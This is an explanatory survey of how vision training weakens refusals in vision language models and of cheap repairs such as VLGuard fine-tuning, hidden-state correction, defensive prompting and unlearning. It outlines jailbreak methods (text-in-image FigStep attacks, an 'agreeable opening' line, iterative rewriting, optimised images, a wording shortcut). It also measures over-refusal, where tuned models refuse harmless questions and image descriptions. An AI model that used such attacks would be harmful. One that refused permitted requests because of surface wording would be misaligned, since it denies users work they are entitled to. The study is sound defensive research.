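# Low-cost safety fine-tuning and defensive prompting for vision language models

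## Why vision training weakens refusals, and how the damage is measured

A vision language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Developers usually build one by taking a text-only model, called the base language model, and training it further on images. The base model has normally already had safety training to refuse requests for help with things like fraud and violence, but it tends to refuse less after the image training.

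A small team can afford to try two repairs. Safety fine-tuning briefly trains the model further on examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Defensive prompting adds an instruction to each request to check for harm before answering. How well either should work depends on how image training weakened the model's refusals. One explanation is that the language model forgets its refusals while it learns about images. The other is that the refusals survive, but an image in the request moves the model's internal state to a region where they work less reliably. Forgetting should weaken refusals even on text-only requests, whereas the shift should weaken them only when the request includes an image.

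### How a VLM is put together

A typical VLM has three parts. A pretrained image encoder turns a picture into numerical features. A projection layer converts those features into tokens, the units a language model processes. The base language model then processes the image tokens along with the user's text and generates the answer.

LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model that most of the early safety work used, joins an image encoder to a language model called Vicuna. MiniGPT-v2, from the same year, builds on Meta's Llama-2-Chat. In both models, training changes the language model and leaves the image encoder fixed. Standard LLaVA-1.5 training updates all of the language model's weights, while MiniGPT-v2 uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

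Leaving the language model unchanged during vision training would better protect its refusals, and some early VLMs did so. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that these models struggled with tasks that combine words and pictures, and later developers trained the language model too. It learns by imitating sample answers to image questions, captioning tasks and requests to locate objects, and very few of these examples call for a refusal.

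### What the language model forgets

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran the basic diagnostic experiment in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, which introduced the VLGuard safety dataset. They gave the same text, without an image, to a base language model and to the VLM built from it, so any difference in their responses had to come from the training.

They took harmful requests from AdvBench and XSTest. AdvBench has 500 harmful instructions, which they tried both as written and with an added line telling the model to open with an agreeable phrase. XSTest has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot" a photo. They counted a request as answered if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The table gives the percentage answered before and after image training.

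| Base model → VLM | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added line | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.28 → 6.45 | 69.42 → 78.27 | 9.5 → 26.5 | 74.0 → 91.2 |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.38 → 2.12 | 49.81 → 74.23 | 5.5 → 10.0 | 75.2 → 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.00 → 19.04 | 7.50 → 22.50 | 3.0 → 16.5 | 68.4 → 88.8 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 34 more of the unsafe XSTest questions than Vicuna-7B did, and 43 more of the safe ones. So image training made the model more willing to answer in general, rather than specifically damaging its judgement of what is harmful. Part of that change is welcome, because Vicuna-7B had refused about a quarter of the safe questions. A repair that only restored Vicuna's behaviour would bring those needless refusals back.

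The measured harm also depends on the scoring method. Zong and colleagues rescored the responses with Llama-Guard, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. On the unsafe XSTest questions, the share of responses rated harmful still rose for the 7B model (from 1.5% to 11.0%) but stayed at 1.0% for the 13B model. They note that Llama-Guard misses some harmful text, so the 13B model may still have become less safe, but the evidence of harm is stronger for the 7B model.

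To test whether the forgetting comes from image training itself or from harmful data, Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard over LLaVA's training set. It flagged 247 items, well under one in a thousand, including sexual material, slurs against religious groups and jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals). Retraining without these items helped but did not fully restore either model's refusals. The 7B model's rate of answering unsafe XSTest questions fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, recovering four of the seventeen points lost. The 13B model recovered 3.5 of 4.5 points, but it still responded to AdvBench prompts with the added line much more often than Vicuna did.

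LoRA weakened refusals more than full training did, which is surprising because it leaves the original weights unchanged. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 31.0% of the unsafe XSTest questions after LoRA training, against 26.5% after full training. Zong and colleagues conjecture that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so picks up the few harmful examples faster. The results for the cleaned 7B models fit this conjecture, since the gap closes (21.5% with LoRA, 22.5% with full training). The cleaned 13B models fit it less well, because the LoRA version still answered more of the unsafe questions (10.5% against 6.5%).

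Lee and colleagues tested the role of data more strictly by filtering both the text and the images in LLaVA's training material, then training Llama-2-Chat 7B on what was left. Across two text-only safety benchmarks, the average share of requests that drew a harmful response rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, increasing as training continued. The model's general language ability hardly changed. Their filters were also automatic classifiers and must have missed some material, but this seems unlikely to explain a rise of 44 points. They also found changes in layers 6 to 14 of the network, which earlier work had linked to safety, and cautiously suggest that these changes may weaken refusals.

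They report that Llama-2-Chat 7B refused 68.0% of the safe XSTest questions before image training and 19.6% after, but Zong and colleagues report that the same model *answered* 68.4% of them. Both teams looked for refusal phrases, so either their prompts or phrase lists differed a great deal or one paper swapped the refusal and answer rates. Both papers report that needless refusals fell, but the rate before image training is uncertain.

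Fine-tuning a finished VLM can erode its safety further. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) tuned Gemma3-4B, a small Google VLM with its own safety training, on 1,500 examples from a dataset pairing photographs of faces with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated, everyday pictures. A second model rated each response for misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three attempts. The average score rose from 1.37 to 70.71. When they replaced 90% of the harmful examples with benign ones, the score still reached 39.12, but they report the same figure for a different run, so one of the two may be a copying error. Later training on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score of the model tuned on all 1,500 harmful examples only to 40.79.

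This damage differs from LLaVA's. Gulati and Raval deliberately trained one small model on harmful data, and they tested question answering rather than agents carrying out tasks. But their results show that text-only tests can miss the damage. The tuned model scored 41.19 on text-only questions, compared with 70.71 on questions with images. With a smaller LoRA setting, the text-only score was 1.19, indistinguishable from an untuned model's.

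### What an image does to the model's internal state

A model may refuse a harmful request given as text but answer it when an image is added. Forgetting cannot explain this difference, because the model's weights are the same in both cases. *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2025) studied the difference using 1,110 harmful text requests from the VLSafe dataset, each paired with an image that the request does not need. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.53% of the requests with the image, 5.52% with a written caption in place of the image, and 1.91% with the text alone.

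A blank image did nearly as much damage as the real one (56.87%), so the picture's content can hardly be the cause. Liu and colleagues examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. When they plotted these in two dimensions, text-only requests and requests with an image formed clearly separate groups. They suggest that safety training taught the base model to refuse requests whose hidden states fall in the text-only region, and that adding an image moves the hidden states out of that region.

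A plot of that kind shows only that the states differ, so they also tried moving them back. Their method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), leaves the weights alone and edits the hidden states while the model runs:

corrected state = original state + α × (text-only state − meaningless-image state)

The bracketed term measures the effect of an image's mere presence, and α sets how much of that effect to remove. Computing the correction separately for each request cut the unsafe rate from 61.53% to 3.15%, while a single correction for the whole dataset cut it to 5.41%. An α of 1 worked best overall, and much higher values made the model too cautious to be useful. The per-request correction did little harm to ordinary ability. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.03% to 66.14%.

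This result is limited to attacks like those in VLSafe, where the harmful content is in the text rather than the image. In a text-in-image attack, the image contains the harmful content and the accompanying text looks harmless, so there is no text-only refusal to restore.

Later work supports the idea of a shift, with complications. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, added a control that the CMRM paper lacks. Perhaps any large enough shove to the hidden states makes a model refuse. So they subtracted the average effect of an image at one layer, and compared this with subtracting a random direction of the same size. The test requests were ones that the model refused as plain text. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals went from 15.9% to 61.9% with the image effect removed and stayed at 15.9% with the random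 direction. The image effect beat the random one clearly in 13 of 15 combinations of model and layer. Harmless and harmful images pushed the hidden states in almost the same direction, which fits the result with blank images. (Confusingly, Yin and colleagues attach the name CMRM to another of their candidates, a direction computed from refused and answered text. It is not the method described above.)

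The size of the safety gain from the correction is much less clear. Those refusal rates come from a search for refusal phrases. When Yin and colleagues had a language model judge the same responses, the average gain shrank from 41 points to 8. The judge counted 81% to 95% of responses as refusals even before the correction, so by that measure most of the attacks had already failed.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, give a more detailed account of what the shift does. They computed a refusal direction, the average difference between hidden states for harmful text that a model refused and harmful text that it answered. Harmful requests with images lined up along the same direction. But the further an image or sound moved a request from its text-only position, the more the refused and answered cases overlapped, and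 the more often the model complied. Partly reversing this movement made the models refuse more, even though Guo and colleagues had removed from their correction anything that pointed towards refusal. If they are right, the model can still refuse but has trouble telling when it should.

The weakness persists in models newer than LLaVA. Without any defence, Qwen3-Omni-30B complied with 83.8% of the harmful image requests in one set of tests. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that strengthening refusal directions learned from text works on images, but unevenly across models and layers, and that it also makes models refuse safe requests unless one first corrects for the shift.

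Both accounts are probably right, but for different parts of the damage. The text-only comparisons detect forgetting. The shift seems to better explain the much larger failures that occur when the input includes an image, at least when the harmful request is in the text. The evidence is weaker when the harmful content is in the image, and those failures may have a third explanation, which is that the models were never shown examples of harmful images.

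### Measures and benchmarks

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, so lower is safer. The harmless rate is the share of responses judged harmless, so higher is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses everything gets perfect scores on the two safety measures but is useless, so neither means much without the over-refusal rate.

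Researchers define these measures differently. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no listed refusal phrase, while Lee and colleagues count it as successful if a classifier labels the response harmful. A rambling, useless answer is a success by the first method but often a failure by the second. Attack success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the scoring matches, and the harmless rate equals 100% minus the attack success rate only when both use the same harmful requests and the same judge.

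Four benchmarks are common. FigStep, the standard text-in-image attack, contains 500 harmful questions written inside images, on ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies forbid. MM-SafetyBench, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), contains 5,040 pairs of malicious queries and related images across 13 scenarios. XSTest, the usual check for over-refusal, contains safe and unsafe questions, but it is text only and cannot show whether a model has started refusing harmless images. MM-Vet contains ordinary questions about images that require several abilities at once, and researchers use it to check whether making a model safer has made it less capable.

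### What a repair costs, and what access it needs

"Low-cost" can refer to different expenses, and the methods do not all reduce the same ones. Collecting safety data and training the model are both one-off expenses. Zong and colleagues used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, to write their data, and they stopped at 2,000 training images because of the expense. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B then took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors.

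Other methods need no training but add computation to every request. The per-request version of CMRM has to run the model on the text alone and again on the text with a meaningless image before it can correct anything. A fixed defensive prompt adds only a few more words for the model to read, but a defence that first has the model inspect the image adds a whole call each time. For a service with heavy traffic, a training-free method of this sort could easily use more computation in total than an hour of training.

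A model becomes less helpful to users when it refuses harmless requests or answers them less well. A multiple-choice test of image understanding can miss these refusals entirely.

The choice of defense also depends on access to the model. Safety fine-tuning requires being able to change the model's weights. Hidden-state corrections leave the weights unchanged but must read and edit the computation as it runs, which the owners of the leading closed models do not allow. Defensive prompting only requires being able to add text before a request. Its effectiveness seems to depend on the model. Yin and colleagues tested a plain instruction to ignore the image. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, at the layer where removing the image effect had worked so well, the instruction left refusals at 14.3%, no better than with no defense. On Qwen2.5-VL, it beat every hidden-state correction they tried and, surprisingly for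 an instruction to ignore the image, did not measurably lower performance on a test of image understanding.

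## VLGuard: adding a small set of safety examples to training

Because image training data contains so few refusals, an obvious fix is to add some. Zong and colleagues built the VLGuard dataset for this purpose and published it in July 2024 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They describe it as the first public safety dataset to combine images with text. It has 2,000 training images with about 3,000 instruction-response pairs, plus a separate test set of 1,000 images.

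### How GPT-4V wrote the dataset

Zong and colleagues took the images from five existing collections. Of the training images, 900 came from Privacy Alert, a collection of Flickr photographs labelled as private or fit to publish. The rest were 500 from a collection of hateful memes, 300 from one of harmful objects such as weapons and cigarettes, 200 from one of clickbait and deceptive adverts, and 100 from one of political memes.

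They sent the images to GPT-4V with a single fixed prompt, which set out these steps:

1. Decide whether the image is harmful.
2. If it is harmful, pick a category, write an instruction about the image, then refuse that instruction and explain why it is inappropriate.
3. If it is safe, write an ordinary question about the image and answer it. Then write an instruction that OpenAI's usage policy forbids answering, and explain the refusal.

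Zong and colleagues drew the categories of privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech from OpenAI's and Meta's published policies. The categories cover much milder requests than AdvBench does. One example pairs a picture that recommends a cure for ringing ears with an instruction to follow the advice. GPT-4V declines, saying that medical guidance should come from a qualified professional. A model trained on such examples learns one company's policy from late 2023 along with the more obvious rules about violence and fraud.

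The training set contains 977 harmful images and 1,023 safe ones. Each harmful image has one refusal, and each safe image has one answer and one refusal, which makes 3,023 pairs. An appendix table swaps the two image counts, but *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025), which retrained several models on the data, also counts 977 harmful images. By either count, about two thirds of the pairs are refusals, which matters for over-refusal.

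VLGuard pairs each safe image with two instructions, one safe and one unsafe. For example, one picture shows a woman watching a musician. The safe question asks what her expression suggests, and the unsafe one asks for personal details about the people shown. Because the picture is the same, the model has to decide from the words which request to refuse. If safe images came only with safe questions, the model would never be trained to refuse a harmful request about a harmless picture, and if they came only with unsafe ones, it might learn to refuse whenever it is given an image. Zong and colleagues also expected the safe instructions to help the model stay useful.

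That last expectation has not held up well. Wang and colleagues removed all the harmless pairs, kept 5,000 ordinary training examples, and retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model still refused every FigStep request, and the share of safe XSTest questions it answered fell only slightly, from 77.2% to 76.8%. So ordinary data seems able to replace the harmless pairs, at least when there is plenty of it.

VLGuard pairs every harmful image with a refusal and never with a harmless question, so the data can teach a model to refuse any question about some pictures. After training, MiniGPT-v2 declined even to say what one picture was about because it classified the picture as sexually explicit. Zong and colleagues present this as an improvement, and for many products it would be. It would be less welcome to a content moderator, or to a blind person who wants to know what somebody has sent them.

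The labels are also imperfect. One of the researchers judged 100 random samples without knowing GPT-4's labels, and agreed with 81. The researcher considered 11 of the 50 samples GPT-4 had labelled safe to be unsafe, and 8 of the 50 it had labelled unsafe to be safe. The paper concludes that the labels largely match human judgement, but disagreement on about one sample in five seems high for data meant to teach a model the boundary between safe and unsafe. With only one human checker, it is hard to know how many of the 19 disagreements were GPT-4's mistakes. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) later found that many of the labels can also be predicted from the wording of the questions.

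### Post-hoc and mixed fine-tuning

Post-hoc fine-tuning starts from a fully trained VLM. Zong and colleagues combined the VLGuard training set with helpfulness data, 5,000 random examples from the model's original training data, to keep the model from learning to refuse by default. They trained LLaVA-1.5 on the combined set for three epochs with a batch size of 128. This took fewer than 200 weight updates, so training the 7B model took less than an hour, and even less with LoRA.

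Mixed fine-tuning adds the safety examples earlier, while the developer is still training the VLM on images. VLGuard makes up only 0.3% of the data in LLaVA-1.5's second training stage, where the model learns to follow instructions about images, and 0.1% in MiniGPT-v2's third stage. Zong and colleagues left all other training settings unchanged. The ordinary data already contains hundreds of thousands of helpful examples, so this method needs no extra helpfulness data.

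Mixed fine-tuning adds almost no compute for a developer who already plans to run the fine-tuning stage. Someone who has downloaded a finished model would have to repeat that whole stage, so the post-hoc method takes them much less compute.

### Results on harmful requests

The VLGuard test set has 558 safe images, each with a safe and an unsafe instruction, and 442 harmful images with one instruction each. Zong and colleagues first tested ten VLMs before any safety fine-tuning. The models answered 62% to 99% of the unsafe instructions on safe images and 42% to 99% of the instructions on harmful images. They then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, with full fine-tuning for LLaVA and LoRA for MiniGPT-v2. The added line in the last column is the request for an agreeable opening.

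| Model | Safe image, unsafe instruction | Harmful image | FigStep | AdvBench, added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 | 78.27 |
| post-hoc | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 13.08 |
| mixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 10.58 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 80.65 | 55.88 | 92.90 | 74.23 |
| post-hoc | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.15 |
| mixed | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 8.46 |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 88.17 | 87.33 | 93.60 | 22.50 |
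| post-hoc | 5.19 | 12.37 | 2.00 | 4.81 |
| mixed | 6.27 | 10.18 | 0.00 | 5.10 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, post-hoc training cut the number of unsafe instructions answered from 488 to 5 on safe images and from 321 to 1 on harmful images. However, the test images come from the same five collections as the training images, and GPT-4V wrote both sets of instructions, so a model could do well partly by recognising the shared style.

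FigStep is a better check because the training set contains nothing built the same way. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from answering 452 of FigStep's 500 requests to answering none, and Llama-Guard classified none of the same responses as harmful based on their content. However, FigStep images look much alike. Each shows a typed heading above an empty numbered list, which the user asks the model to fill in. The paper doesn't test the same format with harmless headings, so it is unclear whether the trained model recognises the harmful request or has learned to refuse typed lists.

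MiniGPT-v2 improved less, and still answered about one in eight of the instructions on harmful images after post-hoc training. Its post-hoc training was lighter than LLaVA's (one pass through the data rather than three, at a lower learning rate than LLaVA's LoRA runs). This may explain some of the difference, but not why mixed training left a similar gap.

LLaVA's defence is weakest against requests with the added line. After post-hoc training, the 7B model still complied with 13.08% of them, although it answered none of the same instructions in their plain form. Vicuna-7B, the base model, complied with 69.42% of the requests with the added line, so on this attack VLGuard did far more than restore the safety lost during image training.

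Attackers who adapt to the model do better. Zong and colleagues tried a method in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. It succeeded on 62% of requests with the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, 34% with the post-hoc version and 20% with the mixed version. They limited the length of the search to save computation, so a longer search would presumably succeed more often.

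They also tested images that an attacker had optimised with full access to the model's weights, measuring the share of responses that an automatic classifier flagged as toxic in any way. With an ordinary image, the share was 39.01% for the original model and 15.17% for the post-hoc version. The attack image raised these to 49.05% and 37.90%, so the post-hoc version under attack was about as toxic as the original was with an ordinary image. The paper leaves this kind of attack to future work, since users of a web service cannot normally see the weights.

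### What human judges preferred

Most of these figures depend on a search for refusal phrases, so Zong and colleagues also had people compare responses. They drew 30 items from each part of the test set and showed three evaluators two responses to each item, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model. The evaluators picked the better response without knowing which model had produced it.

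For the post-hoc version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they preferred the fine-tuned response in 93.33% of cases for unsafe instructions on safe images and 96.67% for harmful images. For safe instructions, they preferred it in 55% of cases, about as expected if training had made no difference. Post-hoc MiniGPT-v2 again did somewhat worse, with 76.67% and 86.67% on the two harmful sets.

The preferences on harmful requests are strong enough to trust despite the small sample. The evidence that ordinary answers are as good as before is weaker, because a moderate loss of quality could easily go unnoticed with 30 items, and the mixed 13B model won only 42% of its comparisons on safe instructions. Results on standard tests are consistent with the 55%, though. LLaVA-1.5-7B's average score on ScienceQA and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, rose from 61.42 to 62.84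 after training.

### Needless refusals, counted

None of those tests measures over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where it is most likely. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) does, at least for text. It has 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can sound dangerous. Some use a word with two meanings, some ask about violence in a video game, and others ask for the definition of a crime. A model that refuses these questions is reacting to their vocabulary rather than the request. The 200 unsafe questions are close copies with the harmless element edited out, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

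Zong and colleagues used these questions to test whether the helpfulness data is necessary. They trained one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard alone, one on VLGuard plus 5,000 LLaVA examples, and one on VLGuard plus 5,000 text-only examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The results below show how many questions each model answered, with Vicuna-7B for comparison.

| Model | Safe questions answered, of 250 | Unsafe questions answered, of 200 |
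|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (base model) | 185 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 228 | 53 |
| VLGuard alone | 104 | 0 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 LLaVA examples | 202 | 12 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 Alpaca examples | 203 | 17 |

Training on safety data alone made the model refuse too many harmless questions. It refused 146, 81 more than Vicuna had, so the base model's caution cannot account for all of them. The model probably over-refused because two thirds of its training examples were refusals, which made refusing the right answer most of the time. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples reduces that share to about a quarter. Whether those examples included images made little difference, which helps anyone who does not have the model's original training data.

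The problem did not show up in the standard tests. The model trained on safety data alone averaged 61.57 across ScienceQA and VizWiz, slightly above the original model.

With helpfulness data added, the model answered 202 safe questions, 26 fewer than the original LLaVA. This is a loss for somebody who already uses LLaVA, because needless refusals rose from 22 to 48. But some of the willingness to answer that image training had added needed to be removed. The repaired model still did better than Vicuna on both counts, answering 17 more of the safe questions and 7 fewer of the unsafe ones.

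The percentage of safe questions a model answers minus the percentage of unsafe ones it answers gives a measure of how well it distinguishes the two. The gap is 64.5 points for Vicuna and 64.7 for the original LLaVA, so image training hardly changed this ability. Training on VLGuard alone narrowed the gap to 41.6 points, while training on VLGuard with LLaVA examples widened it to 74.8, so the combined training improved the model on this measure.

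Post-hoc training looks less effective on the 13B model. The model answered 213 safe questions before the training and 193 after, close to its base model's 188, and the gap stayed at 75.2 points. Here the training seems to have made the model more cautious but no better at telling safe questions from unsafe ones. Mixed training did better, with 210 safe questions answered and only one unsafe one. It was also slightly better for the 7B model, which answered 206 safe questions and 8 unsafe ones.

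These totals do not show which questions each model refused. If the 48 that the repaired 7B model refused are mostly among the 65 that Vicuna refused, then the training has partly restored Vicuna's refusals. If they are different questions, the training has introduced new errors. Phrase searches also count a response as a refusal when it apologises and then answers anyway. Röttger and colleagues, who read the responses, found that this is common in some models. Llama-2-70B-Chat with its original system prompt refused 95 of the 250 safe questions outright and a further 54 in part, while GPT-4 refused 16 outright and 5 in part. The repaired LLaVA's 48 refusals would be high compared with GPT-4 and low compared with Llama-2, but the comparison is only rough because the scoring differed.

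The paper is slightly inconsistent about these extra experiments. It says they used LoRA, but the 202 matches its result for full fine-tuning, and the model it trained with LoRA elsewhere answered 193. Wang and colleagues independently repeated the LoRA training and also got 193. Their model trained on VLGuard alone answered 130 safe questions rather than 104, and scored about five points lower on ScienceQA than the original. The damage therefore varies between runs, but both teams found that the helpfulness data prevents most of it.

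XSTest does not cover requests about pictures, but a model trained on VLGuard still seems to answer everyday ones. Wang and colleagues gave the repaired 7B model 1,000 ordinary examples from each of three image instruction datasets, and it answered at least 98.9% of each set. One of the datasets had supplied the helpfulness data, so a high rate there was expected, but the rates on the other two were nearly the same. These requests are easy, though. A harder test, and one closer to XSTest's text prompts, would be a picture of a kitchen knife with a question about sharpening it.

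### How much data, and whether it needs images

Zong and colleagues varied the number of safety samples from 100 to 2,000 while keeping the helpfulness data constant. A small number was enough to make the model refuse plainly worded harmful requests. With more samples, the model kept getting better at resisting the added agreeable line, and it still answered most of the safe XSTest questions at every sample size. A few hundred samples could therefore be enough for a team worried only about naive misuse, but a team that expects people to try simple tricks has reason to use all 2,000.

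They also tested whether the training carries over to a kind of harm the model has not seen. They trained one model on 500 randomly chosen VLGuard images and another on 500 that included nothing about privacy. The second model still refused every privacy-related request on the harmful test images. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test set has only 69 harmful images under personal data, and a model that had learned to refuse requests about images in general would also refuse them all. We would need to know how the same model handled harmless questions about similar photographs to distinguish between these explanations.

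The comparison with text-only data is directly relevant to why VLMs lose their refusals. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a safety dataset that other researchers had written for language models, and kept the same 5,000 LLaVA examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered.

| Safety data | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, added line | Safe image, unsafe instruction | Harmful image | FigStep |
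|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45 | 78.27 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 0.00 | 8.90 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| VLGuard | 0.00 | 13.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

Text-only training worked well on text, and beat VLGuard on the requests with the added line. It did almost nothing for FigStep, where the model still answered 435 of the 500 requests, which is not so surprising because FigStep puts the harmful words in the picture. More surprisingly, the model still answered 85.13% of the requests that pair an innocent picture with harmful text, even though it had just learned to refuse harmful text. If forgetting were the whole explanation, text-only training should have helped here, so the result fits better with a shift in the model's internal state. But VLGuard's instructions are also much milder than AdvBench's, and some of the gap may come from a text dataset that didn't cover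 requests such as questions about supplements in an advert.

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on their own text-only safety examples and tested it on SafeBench, the question set behind FigStep. A classifier rated 96.4% of its responses safe, compared with 99.2% for a model trained on VLGuard and 50.6% for the original model. They argue that in SafeBench, as in most such benchmarks, the written query repeats the harm shown in the image, so a model can refuse from the text alone. In Zong and colleagues' FigStep example, the text is a neutral request to fill in the list, so it contains nothing harmful for a text-trained model to recognize. If that holds for the rest of their FigStep test, the two results are compatible.

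Hu and colleagues then built a benchmark of about 2,200 cases in which the written query is harmless and only the picture makes it dangerous. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe responses in 6.60% of cases without safety training, 13.99% after text-only training, and 21.26% after training on VLGuard. Nearly four in five responses were therefore still unsafe even after VLGuard training, compared with almost none on VLGuard's own test set. This suggests that the model has mostly learned to refuse requests whose harm is visible in the words or the picture alone, and is much less able to recognize harm that depends on combining the two.

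### Stated limits, and the age of the models

Zong and colleagues present VLGuard as an initial layer of safety. They expect it to match the base language model's refusals in ordinary use and to resist common attacks. They warn that more sophisticated attacks may still succeed, and they leave a larger training set to future work.

The near-zero rates are also evidence only about small, older models that had almost no safety training on images beforehand. All ten models in the comparison date from 2023, and none had more than about 17 billion parameters. Researchers have nevertheless kept using the recipe. *DREAM* (2025) copies the 5,000 helpfulness examples for its own fine-tuning, and *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) still uses VLGuard as its fine-tuning baseline.

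## What VLGuard-trained models learned, and unlearning as an alternative

After VLGuard training, LLaVA's near-perfect refusals on the test set could come from recognising harm or from recognising GPT-4V's phrasing. In *Safety Mirage* (ICLR 2026, revised May 2026), Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations. They found that the first word of a request often decided whether the model refused. They propose replacing this training with unlearning, which removes a model's tendency to produce harmful content without teaching it a fixed refusal.

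### A shortcut in the wording

They describe safety fine-tuning as a search for the model weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

ℓ_u(θ; D_u) + γ × ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

D_u is the unsafe data, and D_r is the retained data, harmless examples on which the model should keep its ordinary abilities. Each ℓ is a loss, a number that falls as the model gets closer to the desired behaviour, and γ sets the weight of the retained data. In VLGuard training, the desired behaviour on D_u is to reproduce the refusal GPT-4V wrote.

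A model can lower ℓ_u by relying on any feature of a request that predicts refusal, even one unrelated to harm. Chen and colleagues call it a spurious correlation when a part of the request that does not affect its basic meaning is strongly associated with the safety label (here, a refusal or an answer) in the training data.

VLGuard contains some very strong correlations between the wording of a question and whether it is safe. "What" opens more than 80% of its safe questions, while "share" occurs only in unsafe ones. "Can" is also closely associated with refusals. This is probably because GPT-4V was prompted to write harmless questions but harmful instructions, and questions and instructions tend to start differently.

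Word counts alone do not prove that a trained model relies on these words. Chen and colleagues tested this by taking harmless requests that began with "share" and replacing that word with a blank. The model became less likely to refuse.

### Harmless requests that open with the wrong word

They then rephrased VLGuard's harmless test questions to begin with "share", as in a request to share the type of drink in a picture. The mixed version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 4.48% of the original questions and 91.76% of the rephrased ones, or about 512 of 558. The post-hoc version's refusal rate rose from 2.69% to 90.83%.

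The original LLaVA refused 0.36% of the questions with either phrasing, so the new phrasing did not make a model without the safety training treat them as harmful. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the pictures shifted the trained models' refusal rates by less than one percentage point, as expected if the shortcut is in the text.

Few people ask a model to "share" what is in a photograph, so the 91.76% refusal rate is closer to a worst case than a typical rate. Many polite requests start with "can", but Chen and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for that word.

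In one of their tests, which involved no rephrasing, the original LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 14.72% of harmless questions from SPA-VL, a large safety dataset by other researchers. The post-hoc version refused 60.38% and the mixed version 68.68%. These questions must be more sensitive than everyday ones, given how many the original model refused. Even so, the rise is several times larger than the one Zong and colleagues measured on XSTest.

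The same weakness lets some reworded harmful requests through.

The trigger word depends on the dataset. For a model trained on SPA-VL, opening harmless questions with "what" raised refusals from about 39% to nearly 79%. Removing "share" from VLGuard would therefore not protect a model trained on other data. Rewriting a dataset so that its safe and unsafe requests open in the same ways would be a more general fix. Chen and colleagues do not test this, so we cannot tell from their results whether unlearning is necessary or whether better-balanced wording would be enough.

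### Two unlearning losses

Their own remedy removes the refusals from ℓ_u. If training never shows the model a stock refusal, the model can't learn to associate "share" with one. They keep VLGuard's harmful requests and replace the imitation loss with one of two losses that other researchers developed for text-only models.

The first comes from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which set out to fix an older method called gradient ascent. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, so that unwanted text becomes less likely. The reversed loss has no lower limit, and training can go on pushing until the model collapses. Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a form of training that uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and keeps only the rejected ones:

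ℓ_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β)

Here p_θ is the probability the current model gives to the unwanted text, and p_ref is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. β is a positive constant, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.6. The loss falls as p_θ falls, but it never goes below zero. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits this lower bound with making training more stable.

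NPO's push also weakens as training proceeds. Its strength relative to gradient ascent is 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p_θ / p_ref. This equals 1 at the start, when the two probabilities are the same, and falls to about 0.12 once the text has become a hundred times less likely. With β close to zero, it would stay near 1 for much longer, and NPO would behave like gradient ascent.

The original method applies the loss to an unwanted response, but Chen and colleagues apply it only to the harmful question. They reason that this forces the model away from its old behaviour on unsafe inputs, though making a question less probable seems an indirect way to change the answer.

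The second loss is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it alongside a test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. RMU acts on the model's hidden states rather than its output:

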